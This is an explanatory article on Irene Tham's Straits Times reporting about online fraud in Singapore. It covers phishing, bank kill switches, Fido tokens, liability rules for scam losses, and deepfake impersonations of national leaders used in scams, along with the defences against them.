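# Irene Tham's coverage of deepfakes, AI-enabled scams and election integrity in Singapore

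## Who is Irene Tham, and which reports are hers?

Irene Tham is the technology editor of The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper. She writes about online fraud, including how criminals get into people's bank accounts, what banks and regulators have done about it, and where the safeguards leave gaps. During the same period, criminals began using artificial intelligence to fake the faces and voices of Singapore's leaders, and in 2024 Parliament banned realistic fakes of candidates during elections. The Straits Times has covered all of this, but Tham's byline appears on stories about account security and payments, while her colleagues wrote the main reports on the election law.

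She has covered technology since 1999, according to her speaker's biography at TechLaw.Fest, a conference on law and technology. She started at the Asian arm of CNET, the technology news site, and joined The Straits Times in 2007 as a reporter covering topics from data privacy and cyber security to AI and smart cities. Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Irene Tham*, another conference biography, adds that she spent a few years between those jobs writing about technology management at Fairfax Business Media in Singapore, and that she now oversees The Straits Times' technology coverage and writes regular columns.

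Tham's story of 8 June 2016, "Public servants' computers to have no Net access", won a Story of the Year award at Singapore Press Holdings, which then owned The Straits Times. Lai (2025) reported in *Straits Times Journalists Win Four Singapore Press Club Awards* that Tham, then 51, had won the club's first award for technology journalism on 16 July 2025, for a piece about a bank customer who lost S$3,000 to fraud even though he had frozen his accounts. She told the paper that people wrongly imagine technology reporters playing with "cool gadgets", when their job is to explain the promises and perils of new developments to everyone.

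### Reports, columns and the desk

In a news report, the writer describes what happened and what the people involved said about it, and tries to keep her own opinion out, whereas a column is signed opinion. The Star published one of Tham's columns for Malaysian readers, *Financial technology without friction can be a very slippery slope* (2023), with a note at the end that the views were the writer's own, and so not those of The Star or The Straits Times.

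Tham is also an editor, and an editor who runs a desk typically assigns and checks stories that other people report and sign. She may well have shaped some of these stories, but readers can't tell how, and a colleague's story isn't evidence of what she thinks. For example, *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods* (Chia, 2024) is Osmond Chia's news report on a conference interview with Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information. It would be wrong to write that "Tham's coverage backed a ban" based on this story, because Chia reported it and the opinions in it about regulating deepfakes are Teo's.

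Her columns also contain a good deal of reporting, so readers need to distinguish her sources' statements from her own opinions, even in a piece that is certainly hers. For *What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill?* (Tham, 2024), which won the press club award, she obtained statements from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, the central bank and financial regulator), the bank and the police, then gave her own view of what MAS ought to change. A kill switch is a bank function that lets customers freeze their accounts when they suspect fraud. Although the piece uncovered something, as an investigative report would, both Lai and the legal news site that reprinted it label it a commentary.

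### The record by date

The Straits Times column *Want to fight scams?* (2023) circulates in a reposted copy that has no byline, but Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP from the Workers' Party, credited it to "Technology Editor Irene Tham" in a speech to Parliament on scam losses four days after it appeared. The speech, *On the Adjournment Motion for Losses from Scams and Malware Fraud* (Lim, 2023), gives the column's title and date in a note.

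Tham's remaining two pieces on the subject are from 2025. The news feature *GovTech Steps Up Singpass Policing to Fight Scams* (Tham, 2025) describes the government team that watches for misuse of Singpass, the login that Singaporeans use for public services and many private ones. The column *Phishing for trouble* (Tham, 2025) is about the plan to issue bank customers with Fido tokens, physical devices that hold a cryptographic key and approve a payment without a password or code that a thief could steal.

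Other writers have the bylines on the deepfake and election stories. Chia (2023) wrote in The Straits Times about a run of faked videos of public figures, a little over six months before the story on a possible ban. Chin (2024) reported the contents of the government's Bill in *Bill to combat digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections tabled in Parliament*. Two weeks later, Soon and Quek (2024) wrote an opinion piece on the subject, *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*; Carol Soon is a researcher at the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank. For the May 2025 general election, Chelvan and Chan (2025) set out the campaign rules in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*. The newspaper describes Vanessa Paige Chelvan as a transport correspondent and Gabrielle Chan as an education reporter, which suggests that this story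 did not come from Tham's desk.

| Date | Byline | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2023 (reprint) | Tham, in The Star | Column | Extra safety steps in online payments |
| 14 September 2023 | Tham, in The Straits Times | Column | Scams and convenient transactions |
| 30 December 2023 | Osmond Chia, in The Straits Times | News | Deepfakes of public figures |
| 10 July 2024 | Chia | News | Temporary deepfake ban under discussion |
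| 10 September 2024 | Chin | News | Election deepfake Bill reaches Parliament |
| 23 September 2024 | Soon and Quek | Opinion | Limits of the election Bill |
| 16 December 2024 | Tham | Column | Bank kill switches |
| 16 April 2025 | Chelvan and Chan | News | Campaign rules for the 2025 election |
| 5 September 2025 | Tham | News feature | The Singpass anti-fraud team |
| 6 November 2025 | Tham | Column | Fido tokens for bank customers |

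No article on deepfakes or on the election law has turned up under Tham's byline. She may have written one, since she has been at the paper for almost two decades and the list above is surely incomplete. But any claim about her position on the election law would need to cite an article she wrote.

### Deepfakes, phishing and impersonation

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. According to Chia's 2023 report, the software needs a library of footage to capture a person's facial expressions and way of speaking. Publicly available online video generators can then match the person's face to a voice in any language. Chia gives the example of the singer Taylor Swift speaking fluent Mandarin. Politicians are convenient subjects for deepfakes because so much footage of them is public. Film-makers have also put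 the technique to legitimate use by bringing dead actors back to the screen.

Phishing is older and needs no such equipment. Digital for Life's *Stay Safe from Phishing Scams* (2024), a leaflet from a government-backed programme on digital skills, defines it as tricking people into giving out passwords, bank account numbers or one-time passwords (OTPs). An OTP is a short-lived code that confirms a single login or payment. It is meant to protect customers whose passwords have leaked, but if a customer types the code into a fake website, the thief can enter it on the real one before it expires.

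A wave of e-mails in 2026 followed this pattern, appearing to come from DBS and POSB, two brands of Singapore's largest bank. Victims entered their banking details and OTPs on fake websites. More than 70 people had lost a total of S$484,000 since 15 January, according to AskGov's *Don't fall for the digital token scam from "banks"*, a notice on the government's public information site. Tham covered a related method at length in 2023, in which the victim installs a malicious app and the thief reads the OTPs from the phone.

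In an impersonation scam, the criminal poses as a trusted person or organisation to obtain money or data. Andres (2026), in *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers*, reported at least 98 cases in under three months in which scammers posed as Ministry of Law officials. Victims lost at least S$8.5 million. The first contact came from someone claiming to work for a bank or telecoms company. Scams by fake government officials were the fifth most common type in Singapore in 2025.

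Phishing and impersonation scams overlap, since a phisher who e-mails customers in a bank's name is impersonating the bank. In practice, they differ in who moves the money. After a phishing attack, the thief usually does it, using stolen credentials and without the customer's knowledge. The victim of a fake official often makes the transfer herself, believing that she is obeying the police. A bank's security checks can stop the thief at login, but they do much less to stop a real customer who has logged in and wants to pay.

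### Which of this fraud needs AI

A simple way to sort the cases is to ask whether the scheme would still work without AI. One 2026 scam clearly would not, because it needed a moving, speaking likeness of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* (2026) describes how the victim first received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, with an invitation to a meeting with Wong. Wong and other officials then appeared to take part in a Zoom call, which the scammers had fabricated, using deepfake technology for portions of it.

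In a case from July 2026, a woman lost more than S$1 million in two weeks to a man on WhatsApp who said he was a police officer and whose profile picture was a photograph of an MP, Cai Yinzhou. AsiaOne's *$1m lost in 2 weeks* (2026) reports that Cai made the case public after the woman came to him for help. The article describes no use of AI, only a copied photograph and two weeks of persuasion. Her loss was more than a hundred times the average in the 2026 phishing wave.

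A growing group of frauds falls between these, with AI helping but not essential. In October 2026 the police warned of a surge in Facebook advertisements for fake "scam recovery" services that featured AI-generated images of police officers (AsiaOne, *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers*, 2026). An actor in a uniform would have worked nearly as well but cost more. If the officers do not exist, the images are not deepfakes in the strict sense, because they misrepresent no real person. A specialist at the police's new Cyber Command told CNA that hackers also use AI to help write malicious code (*Scammers are using AI to commit crimes at speed*, 2026). Scammers also use it to sound convincing. Sun Xueling, then a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in March 2025 that people could no longer spot a scam by its bad English.

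Almost everything Tham has written on fraud, in the pieces listed above, concerns scams that do not need AI. The case she returns to most often is the phishing attack on OCBC, one of Singapore's big three banks, in which some 790 customers lost S$13.7 million in December 2021 and January 2022. (Her September 2023 column dates the attack a year too early, but the later ones date it correctly.) The customer in the kill-switch column lost his money to a hacker with stolen login details, which he had reused across several accounts. AI comes into her reporting in the Singpass feature, where the government team uses it defensively, applying machine learning to pick out unusual activity and alert the police.

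### How much Singapore loses

Scam losses reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, up 70% from 2023, according to the same speech by the minister of state, Sun (2025), in *Committee of Supply Debate 2025 on "Working Together to Fight Scams"*. That implies losses of roughly S$650 million in 2023, close to the S$660.7 million for 2022 in a Straits Times headline that Lim cited in her own speech, so the jump came after two fairly level years. A single theft from one victim's cryptocurrency wallet accounted for S$125 million of the 2024 total, but without that theft losses would still have grown by about half.

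Victims themselves transferred more than 80% of the money lost in 2024. Sun said in the Mandarin part of the speech that investment scams, job scams and the impersonation of government officials did the most damage. Her figures break down the losses by how the money was transferred and how the scammer made contact, but not by whether AI was involved, so they can't be used to estimate losses from deepfakes.

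The police put total scam losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, a slower pace than in 2024. Losses to phishing, the fraud Tham knows best, rose. Her November 2025 column gives them as S$7.3 million, S$13 million and S$30 million for the first six months of three successive years. She was right to call this fourfold rise alarming, but phishing still made up only about 7% of Singapore's scam losses in the first half of 2025.

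The 2026 figures are less complete. Zaihan (2026) reports in *Internet-enabled scams and AI pose challenges, Shanmugam says at MHA scholarship event* that K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, was still warning about AI and internet-enabled scams in August 2026, although the number of cases had fallen. A month later, the MP Liang Eng Hwa asked what the authorities would do about the S$170 million lost to investment scams in the first half of the year. His question and Shanmugam's answer are in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Stepping up of surveillance and enforcement actions against online investment scams* (2026). The S$170 million is more than a third of the amount lost to all types of scam in the first half of 2025.

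## What does Tham say about why scams succeed and who should bear the cost?

Tham attributes many scams to online payment having become too easy. Sellers, banks and payment firms spent years removing steps from purchases, which left thieves with fewer to get past. She wants more of these steps, which the industry calls friction, even if customers complain, and she wants intermediaries to bear more of the losses.

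A mistake of her own in June 2023 helped persuade Tham that e-wallet firms should have to give on-screen warnings, as banks already did. She moved S$135,000 from her bank to Wise, an e-wallet firm, which took the money and converted it into pounds. She learned only afterwards that the rules let her keep at most S$5,000 there overnight and send out at most S$30,000 a year. Undoing the transfer cost her about S$700. No one had defrauded her, as she told readers of The Star, but a warning would have stopped her.

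### A cheap beer advertisement and a hijacked phone

Tham begins her Straits Times column of 14 September 2023 by describing how ordinary scams look. An honest small seller in Singapore may advertise on Facebook, chat with the customer on WhatsApp and then send a link to an order form. Tham's example is Take.sg, which a Facebook engineer built in 2021 to help food hawkers during the pandemic. Scammers copy all these steps, so a buyer who has safely clicked on such links before has little chance of spotting a malicious one.

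Adrian Kong, 50, answered a Facebook advertisement for cheap beer in August 2023. The seller sent him a link to an app that apparently contained malware, software that lets a criminal spy on or control a phone. After midnight, while Kong slept, someone raised his daily limit on PayNow, Singapore's instant transfer service, to S$125,000. The thief then took S$60,000 from his DBS account in four payments.

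His bank's second check should have prevented this. The password tests what the customer knows, and the OTP is supposed to confirm that he also has his phone. But malware on the phone can record the password as he types it, and the thief can also read the OTP because it is sent to or generated on the same phone. Whoever controls the phone can therefore pass both checks. The bank's alerts about a higher limit or a new payee fail for the same reason.

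Tham discussed several remedies, not all of which would have helped Kong. Banks already waited 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the code generator inside a banking app, and Kong wanted a similar wait before a bank raised a transfer limit or sent a large sum. That would have given him until morning to notice. Some experts told Tham that banks should consider bringing back hardware tokens, separate devices whose codes malware on a phone can't read. Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, would not have helped Kong, because the thief emptied his account directly. It protects people from e-commerce scams in which sellers take payment and disappear. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), e-commerce scams were the most frequent type in the first half of 2026 but accounted for only 2% of the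 money lost.

She also defended an OCBC security feature that customers disliked. In August 2023 the bank's app began blocking online banking on phones with risky apps, but it wrongly flagged legitimate ones, including Microsoft's and Google's login tools. Tham thought the feature was worth the inconvenience because the bank said it had already saved at least 30 customers from losing more than S$2 million. She seems to have been right. Gan Kim Yong, replying for the prime minister, told Parliament in 2024 that malware scams had fallen significantly by the end of 2023, after banks started blocking infected phones (Leader of the Opposition, *Update on Implementation of Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams*, 2024). Major banks have since adopted Kong's delay too, with cooling periods before they raise a transaction limit.

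Sylvia Lim, the opposition MP, drew on the column twice in her speech of 18 September 2023. She first cited Tham's view that banks should accept more responsibility and customers more inconvenience, and added that the regulator should do more too. She later cited the passage on hardware tokens, but stated it a little more strongly than Tham had. Tham wrote that some experts thought it might be time to consider reviving the tokens, while Lim said experts believed the time had come. Lim asked MAS to get banks to promote physical tokens as the default.

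The government turned her down that November. Lawrence Wong, who became prime minister the following year, replied that the three local banks and some foreign ones already gave hardware tokens to customers who asked, so MAS did not need to require them. The exchange appears in the Leader of the Opposition's *Hardware Tokens as Option for Bank Customers to Enhance Security* (2023). Within two years MAS was planning to issue a new kind of token nationwide.

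### The frozen account that still paid out

The POSB customer in Tham's kill-switch column phoned in October 2024 to freeze his cards and savings. The hacker had used the customer's stolen login details to take over his e-SIM, the software version of a SIM card, and could then receive his one-time passwords. A day after the call, the hacker moved S$3,000 from the customer's POSB account to his Wise wallet and sent it overseas.

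The top-up went through Giro, a direct-debit system that dates from 1984. Once a customer authorises a Giro link, money can move through it without further approval. MAS had made the kill switch compulsory but had not standardised what it did, and Tham found that banks differed on whether it cut Giro links. OCBC, Citibank and HSBC cut them, while DBS, POSB, UOB, Standard Chartered and Maybank left them running. Not all of the banks explained this on their websites.

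The banks that left Giro running had a decent reason. DBS told Tham that it wanted salaries to keep arriving and bills to get paid, and that customers could ask it to cut Giro as well. But a customer who has just discovered a theft is unlikely to think of Giro. Tham could not find out whether POSB had explained the gap to this man. The newspaper understood that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the bank and his telecoms company. Lim had complained about such agreements in her 2023 speech, saying that banks offered customers small goodwill payments if they stayed silent and gave up further claims.

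Tham proposed that MAS either include Giro in every kill switch or stop people from using Giro to top up e-wallets. The second option looks better because cutting all Giro links might make people hesitate to use the switch, and wallet users can still top up by PayNow or card, which every bank's kill switch already blocks. She also pointed out that more money was at risk because the law now let people hold up to S$20,000 in an e-wallet instead of S$5,000.

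Official advice has since moved towards her first option. ScamShield's *Kill Switch*, a page on the government's anti-scam site, says the function stops outgoing Giro payments and pre-arranged transfers. This is general public guidance, so it doesn't prove that every bank has changed its system. In 2026 MAS and the banks also moved to tighten Giro, but because of billing errors, not theft, according to The Straits Times' *MAS banks to tighten GIRO safeguards after double charging incidents*. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Cases involving fraudulent or erroneous GIRO transactions* (2026) confirms that the police do not count fraudulent Giro cases, so nobody can say how often criminals use the method Tham exposed.

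### How a Fido token defeats a fake website

The hardware tokens that banks issued in the 2000s displayed a code, which a customer could still type into a fake website. A Fido token gives her no code to type. When she registers it with her bank, the token creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one, which can check signatures but not produce them. To approve a payment, she connects the token to her laptop or phone and unlocks it, usually with a fingerprint or PIN. The token then signs the bank's request with the private key, and the bank checks the signature.

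In her November 2025 column, Tham stressed that a thief would have to steal the token itself. That is true, but the token defeats phishing because each pair of keys works only with the website where the customer registered it. Even if a perfect copy of her bank's site fools the customer, the token has no key for that address and signs nothing, so she has nothing to give away.

Tham liked the technology but doubted the plan. The simplest instructions she found, from Microsoft, had at least 13 steps, and customers would also have to set a PIN or store a fingerprint. A basic token cost US$29 on Amazon, and one with a fingerprint reader cost up to US$90. Vendors advise buying a second as a backup, and MAS had not said who would pay. Someone who lost a token would have to cancel it separately with every service that used it. She also wondered who would provide phone support when millions of customers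 needed help. She noted that no bank anywhere had issued Fido tokens to all its customers.

This is in some tension with her 2023 advice that consumers should accept inconvenience for the sake of safety. In 2025 she complained about inconvenience that the banks had not planned for, which is fair, though some of it looks fixable. For instance, a bank could register the token at a branch before handing it over.

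Her objection about merchants is harder to answer. A bank token protects the bank's own website and app, but shoppers can still enter their card numbers on a fake shop's page, and most online shops do not support Fido. Tham cited the police as saying phishing victims in the first half of 2025 had mostly given away card details and authentication codes. The planned token was for high-value bank transfers, so it would have done little to help them.

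### The token plan in 2026

SUTD's *New physical security token could be introduced this year* (2026), a summary of a report in the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao, said in January that MAS and the banks' association were testing a token that customers would plug in to approve risky transfers. In *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* on 28 July, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun (2026; not the reporter Osmond Chia) mentioned the device only as something under study. He said MAS and the banks were looking at Fido security keys and software passkeys "so that the industry is ready when these are needed", but gave no launch date.

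A passkey uses the same kind of key pair but stores the private key on the customer's phone or computer, so there is no gadget to buy or lose. Passkeys deal with several of Tham's objections. Singpass introduced them on 1 July 2026, at first for iPhone users on mobile browsers. But it still accepts the older methods, including OTPs by text message, so scammers can still use a fake site to ask for those.

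Phishing losses fell without the token, from S$30 million in the first half of 2025, the figure that alarmed Tham, to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. This may be why MAS no longer seems in a hurry, though Chia did not give it as a reason.

### The customer who approves the payment

Phishing accounted for a small share of scam losses. In the first half of 2025 it made up about 7% on the police's first figures, or 6% on their revised total of S$500.2 million. A year later its share was just over 2%. A token that stopped every phishing attack would have prevented less than a tenth of the losses.

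Tham wrote that a Fido token would not be an ironclad guarantee against scams unless all websites supported it. Even universal support would not make it one, because scammers can persuade customers to approve payments themselves. A Fido signature proves that the customer's own token approved the payment on the bank's real website. If a man posing as a police officer has talked her into moving her savings to a "safe account", she still logs in to the right site, plugs in her token and approves the transfer. In the first half of 2026, 80.8% of reported scams involved transfers that victims made themselves.

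Banks have been phasing out OTPs at login for customers with a digital token, according to FF News' *Banks in Singapore to Strengthen Resilience Against Phishing Scams*. But the police now describe scams in which victims authorise the thief's transaction on their own digital tokens, after fake courier messages ask them for a small redelivery fee.

Experts quoted in the Lianhe Zaobao report suggested that having to find and plug in a token might make some people stop and think. This would probably not have stopped the OCBC customer in Chua's (2024) *'We couldn't save her from herself'*, who wanted to send S$20,000 abroad. Five officers from the bank and the police called her at least five times over three days to talk her out of it.

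Money Lock looks more useful against this kind of persuasion. It lets customers set aside savings that can't be transferred online, and Tham wrote that they must go to a branch or a cash machine to get the money out. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked up close to S$49 billion. A determined victim can still make the trip, but it takes longer than a transfer by phone, and a bank clerk may ask questions.

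### Who pays when the safeguards fail

Since 16 December 2024, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has set out when banks and telecoms companies must compensate victims of certain phishing scams. Tham (2024) covered the final version in a news story, *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*, without giving an opinion. Tham explained that investigators look first at the bank or e-wallet firm, which pays the whole loss if it failed in any of its five duties, such as sending real-time alerts. If it met all five, they turn to the telecoms company, which has three duties, including filtering out text messages with known phishing links. If that company also complied, the customer bears the full loss.

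Compensation therefore depends on whether a company broke a rule, not on how blameless the victim was. The four telecoms companies said on the day of the announcement that they already met all their duties. Customers still gain something, because they previously had to show they had not been negligent.

The framework covers phishing through fake websites and similar digital means, but excludes malware, hacking, identity theft, investment scams and love scams. Kong would get nothing under it because scammers used malware to empty his account. The POSB customer would get nothing either, because that case began with stolen credentials. They could only ask for a goodwill payment, which the banks' association says may cover the full loss when the scam was entirely outside the customer's control.

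The banks' duty to act when an account is drained rapidly might still have helped Kong indirectly. Banks must now block or hold suspicious transactions of more than S$25,000 for 24 hours if an account with at least S$50,000 loses over half its balance within a day. Kong's S$60,000 would have met that condition if he had less than S$120,000 in the account.

Lim wanted Singapore to go much further and copy Britain, where banks were due from 2024 to reimburse victims in full unless the customer had been grossly negligent or dishonest. The sending and receiving banks would each pay half within five business days. She argued that banks can see an account being emptied when customers usually can't, and that a bank that has to refund fraud will work harder to prevent it. She cited a senior official at the British bank TSB, who said that refunding victims had led the bank to do so. The British plan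 also covered people who had been tricked into making the transfer themselves, whom Singapore's framework mostly leaves out. It did not cover international or cryptocurrency payments.

The authorities' main reply has been that refunds make people careless. When MAS first described its plans, Mothership (2022) reported the principle that banks should bear an appropriate share of losses, but compensation must not weaken customers' incentive to be vigilant. This argument is not very convincing in a case like Kong's, since he was asleep when the money was taken, and Lim's exception for gross negligence would still exclude reckless customers.

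Gan, by then also chairman of MAS, made a better argument in MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Banks struggle to tell a payment made under deception from an ordinary one, because the real customer makes both, and many of the transactions they flag are legitimate. If banks had to refund every deceived customer, they would probably delay many more legitimate payments. Tham might accept those delays, given what she has written about friction, but she has not called for full reimbursement in these pieces.

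Tham did call for e-commerce and social media companies to bear a share of the losses. Her argument, like Lim's about banks, is about incentives. She argues that a platform that pays part of the loss is more likely to check its sellers and advertisers, or to offer escrow. Police figures support her focus on these companies. In the first half of 2026, scammers first approached 89% of victims through online platforms, and Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram accounted for 34.1% of cases. Facebook could have vetted the beer advertisement before Kong saw it, whereas his bank became involved only after the malware was on his phone.

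MAS and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the telecoms regulator, still left the platforms out. The Straits Times' *Banks to have real time fraud detection from mid 2025* gives their reasons: most payout schemes elsewhere cover only banks, so Singapore had already gone further by adding telecoms companies, and the government had other powers over platforms. It is also hard to divide the blame when a victim sees an advertisement on one service, chats on another and pays through a bank weeks later. But under the framework, each company already has a list of duties and must pay if it breaks one, regardless of its share of the blame. A duty to verify advertisers would fit that design.

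The other powers come mainly from the Online Criminal Harms Act, a 2023 law that lets the authorities order platforms to act against criminal content, including scams. In August 2026 the police issued stricter codes under the Act. The e-commerce code adds to existing rules on seller checks and payment protection, and comes close to what Tham wanted from escrow. The government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for platforms that disobey. Victims would not receive that money, so someone in Kong's position would still depend on his bank's goodwill.

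## How are deepfakes of Singapore's leaders used in fraud, and what can stop them?

Tham's colleagues at The Straits Times, such as Osmond Chia and David Sun, have covered deepfake impersonation, but no article by her on it has turned up. Criminals have used leaders' faces mainly in advertisements, where a minister seems to recommend an investment to anyone scrolling past, and in staged meetings, where he seems to address one chosen victim. The meetings take far more preparation but can bring in millions of dollars from a single person.

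### The advertisements of December 2023

In December 2023, a faked video of Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, spread on Facebook and Instagram. According to The Straits Times' *Deepfake video of DPM Wong promoting investment scam circulating online* (2023), its makers took the paper's own footage of Wong answering reporters' questions and altered his mouth to fit a new soundtrack, which imitated his pitch and intonation and promoted an investment scam. The paper's logo appeared in the top right-hand corner. SPH Media, its publisher, said that neither it nor the paper had made or published the video.

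Most of what viewers saw, including the face and the setting, was therefore real. The scammers had to fake only the mouth and the voice. The logo also helped, because people who would ignore an anonymous investment tip might believe a news clip.

Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, warned the public on 29 December about a similar video of himself. A third fake showed his wife, Ho Ching, a former chief executive of the state investment company Temasek, and ran as an advertisement before YouTube videos. Google, which owns YouTube, removed it and closed the channel behind it. Chia noted in *Public urged to be on guard* that Google did not say whether it had vetted the advertisement before running it. Some deepfakes that month were not attempts to get money. Wong had also warned about deepfake posts claiming that the authorities planned another "circuit breaker", Singapore's term for its Covid-19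 lockdown.

The pages behind such advertisements can be hard to police. The Straits Times' *Readers beware* (2025) describes fake versions of the newspaper's website that featured prominent figures and showed different content to different visitors. The same link might open a page about food on an office device with strong security settings, but a fake news article on a personal device. A platform's reviewers could presumably be fooled in the same way. They have a better chance of spotting the fraud in the advertisement itself, because the famous face has to appear there to attract anyone.

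Individual losses can be fairly small. ScamShield's *The Straits Times Column*, a series the newspaper produces with the police, includes the case of a retiree who lost just over S$4,000 in an investment scheme after watching a deepfake video. Scammers who advertise can profit from small sums because they reach so many people.

### How a businessman lost S$4.9 million

The May 2026 fraud had a much narrower target. The Singapore Police Force said in its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) that the scammers seemed to be choosing business people who had dealt with government officials before. Such people would be less surprised than most by a message from a senior civil servant.

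The victim first received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with the prime minister. He also got an e-mail in the Secretary's name asking for urgent funds because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. The e-mail came from an address at Proton, a public e-mail provider, rather than a government address. It included what looked like an official letter of guarantee with the prime minister's signature, promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He then signed a non-disclosure agreement.

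Much of the deception took place through these documents, before any deepfake appeared. The letter made a huge payment look like a short loan to the state, and the agreement gave him a reason not to consult his bank, his colleagues or a lawyer.

The Zoom call that followed appeared to include President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Prime Minister Wong, the minister Indranee Rajah, officials from MAS, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment firm BlackRock. The police explained that in such cases, the victim is introduced as one of the private-sector guests, and the officials brief the meeting on Hormuz. A deepfake of Wong then gives closing remarks that acknowledge the victim's attendance. Beltran (2026) highlighted this detail in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, describing a fake prime minister who thanked a stranger for his time.

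The call probably wasn't live, although the thanks made it feel that way. The police concluded that the scammers had prepared the speech in advance and laid it over videos of the officials. They could record the personal thanks because they already knew who would attend. A guest at a briefing full of dignitaries is also unlikely to interrupt with a question that might expose the recording.

After the call, a scammer posing as a lawyer made the final request for money. The victim made a series of transfers totalling at least S$4.9 million to a company bank account that the scammers had given him. Since he approved the payments himself, a Fido token would not have stopped them. On 14 May he suspected something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who had not sent him anything.

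His loss was almost 70 times the 2025 average of about S$72,000 for scams by fake government officials. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024) had already described a case that used the same basic method, in which a finance worker paid scammers US$25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer.

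### Can people learn to spot a deepfake?

After obtaining footage of the Zoom call, the police listed three signs that it was fake. The speech did not match the speakers' lips. All the audio came through one Zoom account instead of each participant's own. The background was distorted, with a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the foreground.

The signs were easier for the police to spot because they were studying a recording they already knew was fake, while the victim was trying to follow a briefing about a crisis. Bad lip-syncing also looks much like a poor internet connection, and ordinary virtual backgrounds distort the edges of people's heads. The most useful clue is that the participants shared a single account, because it concerns how the scammers set up the call rather than picture quality. But real officials in one meeting room might share an account too, and scammers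 could give each fake participant a separate one next time.

Experts don't seem to do much better than the public at spotting deepfakes. In October 2024 the organisers of an anti-scam summit asked about 100 police officers, bankers and technology staff to judge whether each video in a series was real or AI-made. After three rounds only a handful had made no mistakes, according to David Sun (2024), in *What happens when it becomes almost impossible to spot a scam*. If everyone had guessed at random, about 12 would have made none. Aileen Yap, a senior officer in Singapore's Anti-Scam Command, was among the handful, but she said she had spotted the fake only because she knew one of the people in it.

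This was a conference demonstration with three rounds, and the organisers may well have picked hard examples. But a Cyber Security Agency survey also suggests that deepfakes are hard to spot. Only one in four people in Singapore could tell a deepfake video from a real one, according to Techgoondu's *AI deepfakes are being weaponised and people are not ready* (2025). The article also describes a clip its writer made with Google's video generator, which many friends and relatives did not realise at first was AI-generated. Video generators have kept improving, so people would probably do worse today.

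### Asking the real person

Contacting the supposed speaker through a separate, known channel works even against a perfect fake, while looking for flaws works only if the scammer has made a mistake. If the businessman had looked up the Cabinet Secretary's office on a government website and phoned it, the scammers could have fooled him only by controlling the office's phone line as well. His one contact with the real official exposed the fraud at once, but he had already paid.

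A phone number used to check a message has to come from a source the scammer does not control, because a number in the fake e-mail would lead to an accomplice. Replying to the same WhatsApp account does not verify the sender either. The Cyber Security Agency's advisory recommends using a separate channel when a suspicious message seems to come from someone the recipient knows. It also suggests asking about something only the two of them would know, which is a good test for a relative but does not work for a prime minister the recipient has never met.

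The main weakness of this check is that people have to decide to make it, and scammers use secrecy and deadlines to stop them. Some victims might also feel foolish calling the prime minister's staff to ask whether he is really the person on the Zoom call. The government's 1799 helpline gives them someone less intimidating to call.

An even simpler defence is to remember what officials never ask people to do, and the authorities have made their advice on this firmer. In 2024 the agency said public officials were "unlikely" to ask people to put money into outside investment schemes. In May 2026 the police said officials will not do so and will never ask anyone to transfer money. The police applied the rule on transfers to e-mails and phone calls in their advisory of 14 May, and added video calls two days later. Anyone who remembers these rules can reject both the 2023 advertisements and the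 Zoom request without having to judge whether the video is real.

### What signed footage can prove

Provenance data is attached to a file and records where the file came from and how people have edited it. It helps identify genuine material, so nobody has to prove that the rest is fake. *Govts, people must join hands to fight deepfakes* (Koh, 2024) describes a version that Sony builds into cameras. The camera creates a "digital birth certificate" for an image when it takes the picture, and the certificate stays with the image through later edits. The certificate also records whether the camera was pointing at a three-dimensional object or at another picture, so a forger can't make a fake look authentic by photographing it.

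Such a device signs a short fingerprint of the file, much as a Fido token signs a payment. If someone later changes the image, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and anyone with the right software can detect the change.

If The Straits Times had signed its footage of Wong in this way, it could have shown which version was the original, and the scammers could not have passed off their version under the same signature. But they could have posted it unsigned, and Facebook users would have seen nothing odd, because most genuine videos are unsigned too. Many ordinary steps, such as recording a screen, also remove the signature data. Even a valid signature shows only where a recording came from, not whether the person in it is telling the truth.

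The Cyber Security Agency noted in 2024 that Meta and OpenAI planned to label AI-made content. These labels are a useful warning, but a scammer can choose a tool that doesn't add them. Provenance labels are therefore likely to help newsrooms and investigators more than a person deciding whether to trust an advertisement.

### What the police ordered Meta to do

Platforms can act before anyone has to make that decision. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police have particular items blocked or removed. More than nine in ten of the items taken down under the Act have been scams (Chua, 2026, *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*). The police can also issue an implementation directive, which requires a platform to adopt specified safeguards.

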